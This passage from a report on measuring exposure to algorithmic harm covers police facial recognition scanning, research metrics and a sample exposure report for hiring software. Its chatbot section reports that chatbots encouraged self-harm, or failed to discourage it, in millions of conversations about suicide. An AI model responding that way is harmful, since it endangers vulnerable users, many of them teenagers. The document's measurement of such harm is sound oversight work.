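The other comparison is between hotspots where the Met used cameras and similar hotspots where it didn't. The Met already has the scores needed for this. Suppose that, among hotspots with similar scores, it used cameras in 60 of the 400 with above-average Black populations and in 30 of the 600 others. Those rates are 15% and 5%, and recorded crime doesn't explain the difference. The Met would have to explain it some other way, perhaps by the width of the pavements.

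The court also held that nothing material had changed since *Bridges*. But the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020) describes watchlists of 400 to 800 people and about 500,000 faces scanned over two years. In the eight months after September 2024, the Met scanned 1.7 million faces and compared them with watchlists averaging 15,537 people. The technology may work the same way, but the exposure is much greater, and longer watchlists tend to produce more false alerts per scan.

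### What researchers measure

Published research has the same gap as the law. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness and privacy from 257 computing papers and sorted the measures by the part or parts of the system each one examines.

| Part of the system | Share of measures |
|---|---|
| Model | 57.3% |
| Output | 42.6% |
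| User's interaction with the output | 25.4% |
| Data or input | 16.2% |

Among the 367 fairness measures, 87.5% examined the model or its output. Rismani and colleagues found no case where anyone had traced a measurement of one component to harm that users experienced. Only about 27% of the measures had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of those papers discussed what threshold should cause concern.

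The review's main search ended in August 2023 and covered computing journals and conferences, so it misses recent work and most social science. The studies of police stops and tax audits described earlier measure exposure, but they come from economics, statistics and political science. An auditor who looks only at the computing literature will find few methods for measuring exposure.

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a way to separate the steps between an error and a harm:

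expected harm per exposure = chance of a failure × chance that the failure harms someone × severity

Safeguards, such as an officer who throws out a false alert, act on the middle term. Multiplying the result by the exposure rate gives expected harm per person, as in the harm identity. The framework treats harm that occurs without any failure separately. Srivastava notes that nobody has yet tested the framework empirically.

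### Counting exposure with poor data

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) define exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur" in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Counts of reported AI incidents rise when systems become more harmful, but also when more people use them or journalists pay more attention, so they estimate harm and exposure separately.

They rank the ways of doing so by the strength of the evidence:

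1. Read the figure from an authoritative source. The Met's count of faces scanned would qualify.
2. Combine partial sources, as Sheng and colleagues did when they estimated the number of cameras in a city from street photographs.
3. Ask experts for a plausible range.
4. Abstain, if the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

The last option, "nobody can estimate this", is useful for audits because it shows a regulator what data to demand, whereas a blank field tends to look like zero.

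The paper's main example is Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. It estimates that they had about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share of conversations with these harmful responses fell from about 60% to 33%, while their total number grew by two-thirds. Someone who saw only the total would conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous to use.

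### Why chatbot exposure is hard to measure

These estimates depend on several assumptions. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues combined that figure with estimates of ChatGPT's weekly users, the share of those users who are American, and ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots. They assumed that people use other companies' chatbots in the same way, although Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini, the second-largest, by May 2026.

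Outsiders can photograph a camera or request a dispatch log from a city, but only an AI company can see its users' conversations. Public data about those users is mostly totals. People also reach the same model through a search engine or another firm's app, and one person may hold several accounts. Even the company might struggle to compare groups, because accounts rarely record race or income.

Averages can hide large differences between groups. Suppose teenagers make up a tenth of a chatbot's users, and 0.6% of them have such conversations in a week, compared with 0.1% of adults. The overall rate is still 0.15%, but teenagers account for 40% of the people at risk. This matters because most well-known suicide cases involve teenagers, and Mengesha and colleagues had to treat conversations the same regardless of age.

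Surveys can measure AI use by age, income or race without access to any company's logs, but they rely on people's memories and can't show how the chatbot replied. In a 2025 survey, 52% of American teenagers said they regularly used AI companions, chatbots designed for personal conversation, and 12% used them for emotional support. A company could reveal much more, without exposing any individual conversation, by publishing the number of weekly users and risky conversations by age band, country and language.

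### A one-page exposure report

An organisation that already pays for a bias audit could attach a page to it. The example below is for the invented retailer, whose software would pass New York's audit with an impact ratio of 1. It compares only two groups for brevity, but a real report would include every group in the audit.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and period | Software that scores video interviews, December 2025 to November 2026 |
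| What it decides | It rejects applicants below a set score, and no recruiter watches the interview |
| Where it runs | Shop and warehouse jobs |
| Where it could run but doesn't | Head-office jobs, where recruiters read every application |
| Who chose this, and why | Head of recruitment, because shop and warehouse jobs attract the most applicants |
| One exposure | One interview scored |
| Comparison population | Everyone who applied for any job: 2,100 Black applicants and 2,900 others |
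| Exposures | 2,800 interviews by 2,000 Black applicants, and 2,400 by 2,000 others |
| Exposure rate | 1.33 interviews per Black applicant and 0.83 per other applicant, a ratio of 1.6 |
| Burden of each exposure | About 30 minutes unpaid, or 40 minutes per Black applicant and 25 per other applicant |
| Error rate per exposure | 6% in both groups |
| Harm rate per person | 80 wrongful rejections per 1,000 Black applicants and 50 per 1,000 others |
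| Safeguards | Applicants can request a recruiter's review. They did so after 2% of rejections of Black applicants and 4% of others |
| Evidence of benefit | None yet. The retailer hasn't tested whether scores predict job performance |
| Change since last year | The exposure ratio rose from 1.3 when the retailer added warehouse jobs |
| Strength of evidence | Interviews: direct count. Errors: sample of 200 rejections per group |
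| Unknown | How many people gave up when they reached the video interview |
| Next step | From March 2027, a recruiter will watch every rejected interview before the retailer replies |

The retailer would find most of these entries in its own hiring records, but the error rate takes more work. Recruiters watched 200 randomly chosen rejected interviews from each group and would have passed 20 in each, or 10%. Since the software rejects 60% of interviews, this comes to 6% of all interviews. The true share of rejections that were wrongful could be anywhere from 7% to 15% in either group, so the samples are too small to rule out a difference in errors between the groups. The exposure ratio has no sampling error because it comes from a full count.

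The next step would take the retailer about 520 hours a year, at ten minutes for each of 3,120 rejected interviews. It would prevent most wrongful rejections in both groups but would not reduce the unpaid half-hours. To address those, the retailer would have to interview fewer people by video or show that the interviews are worth the time.
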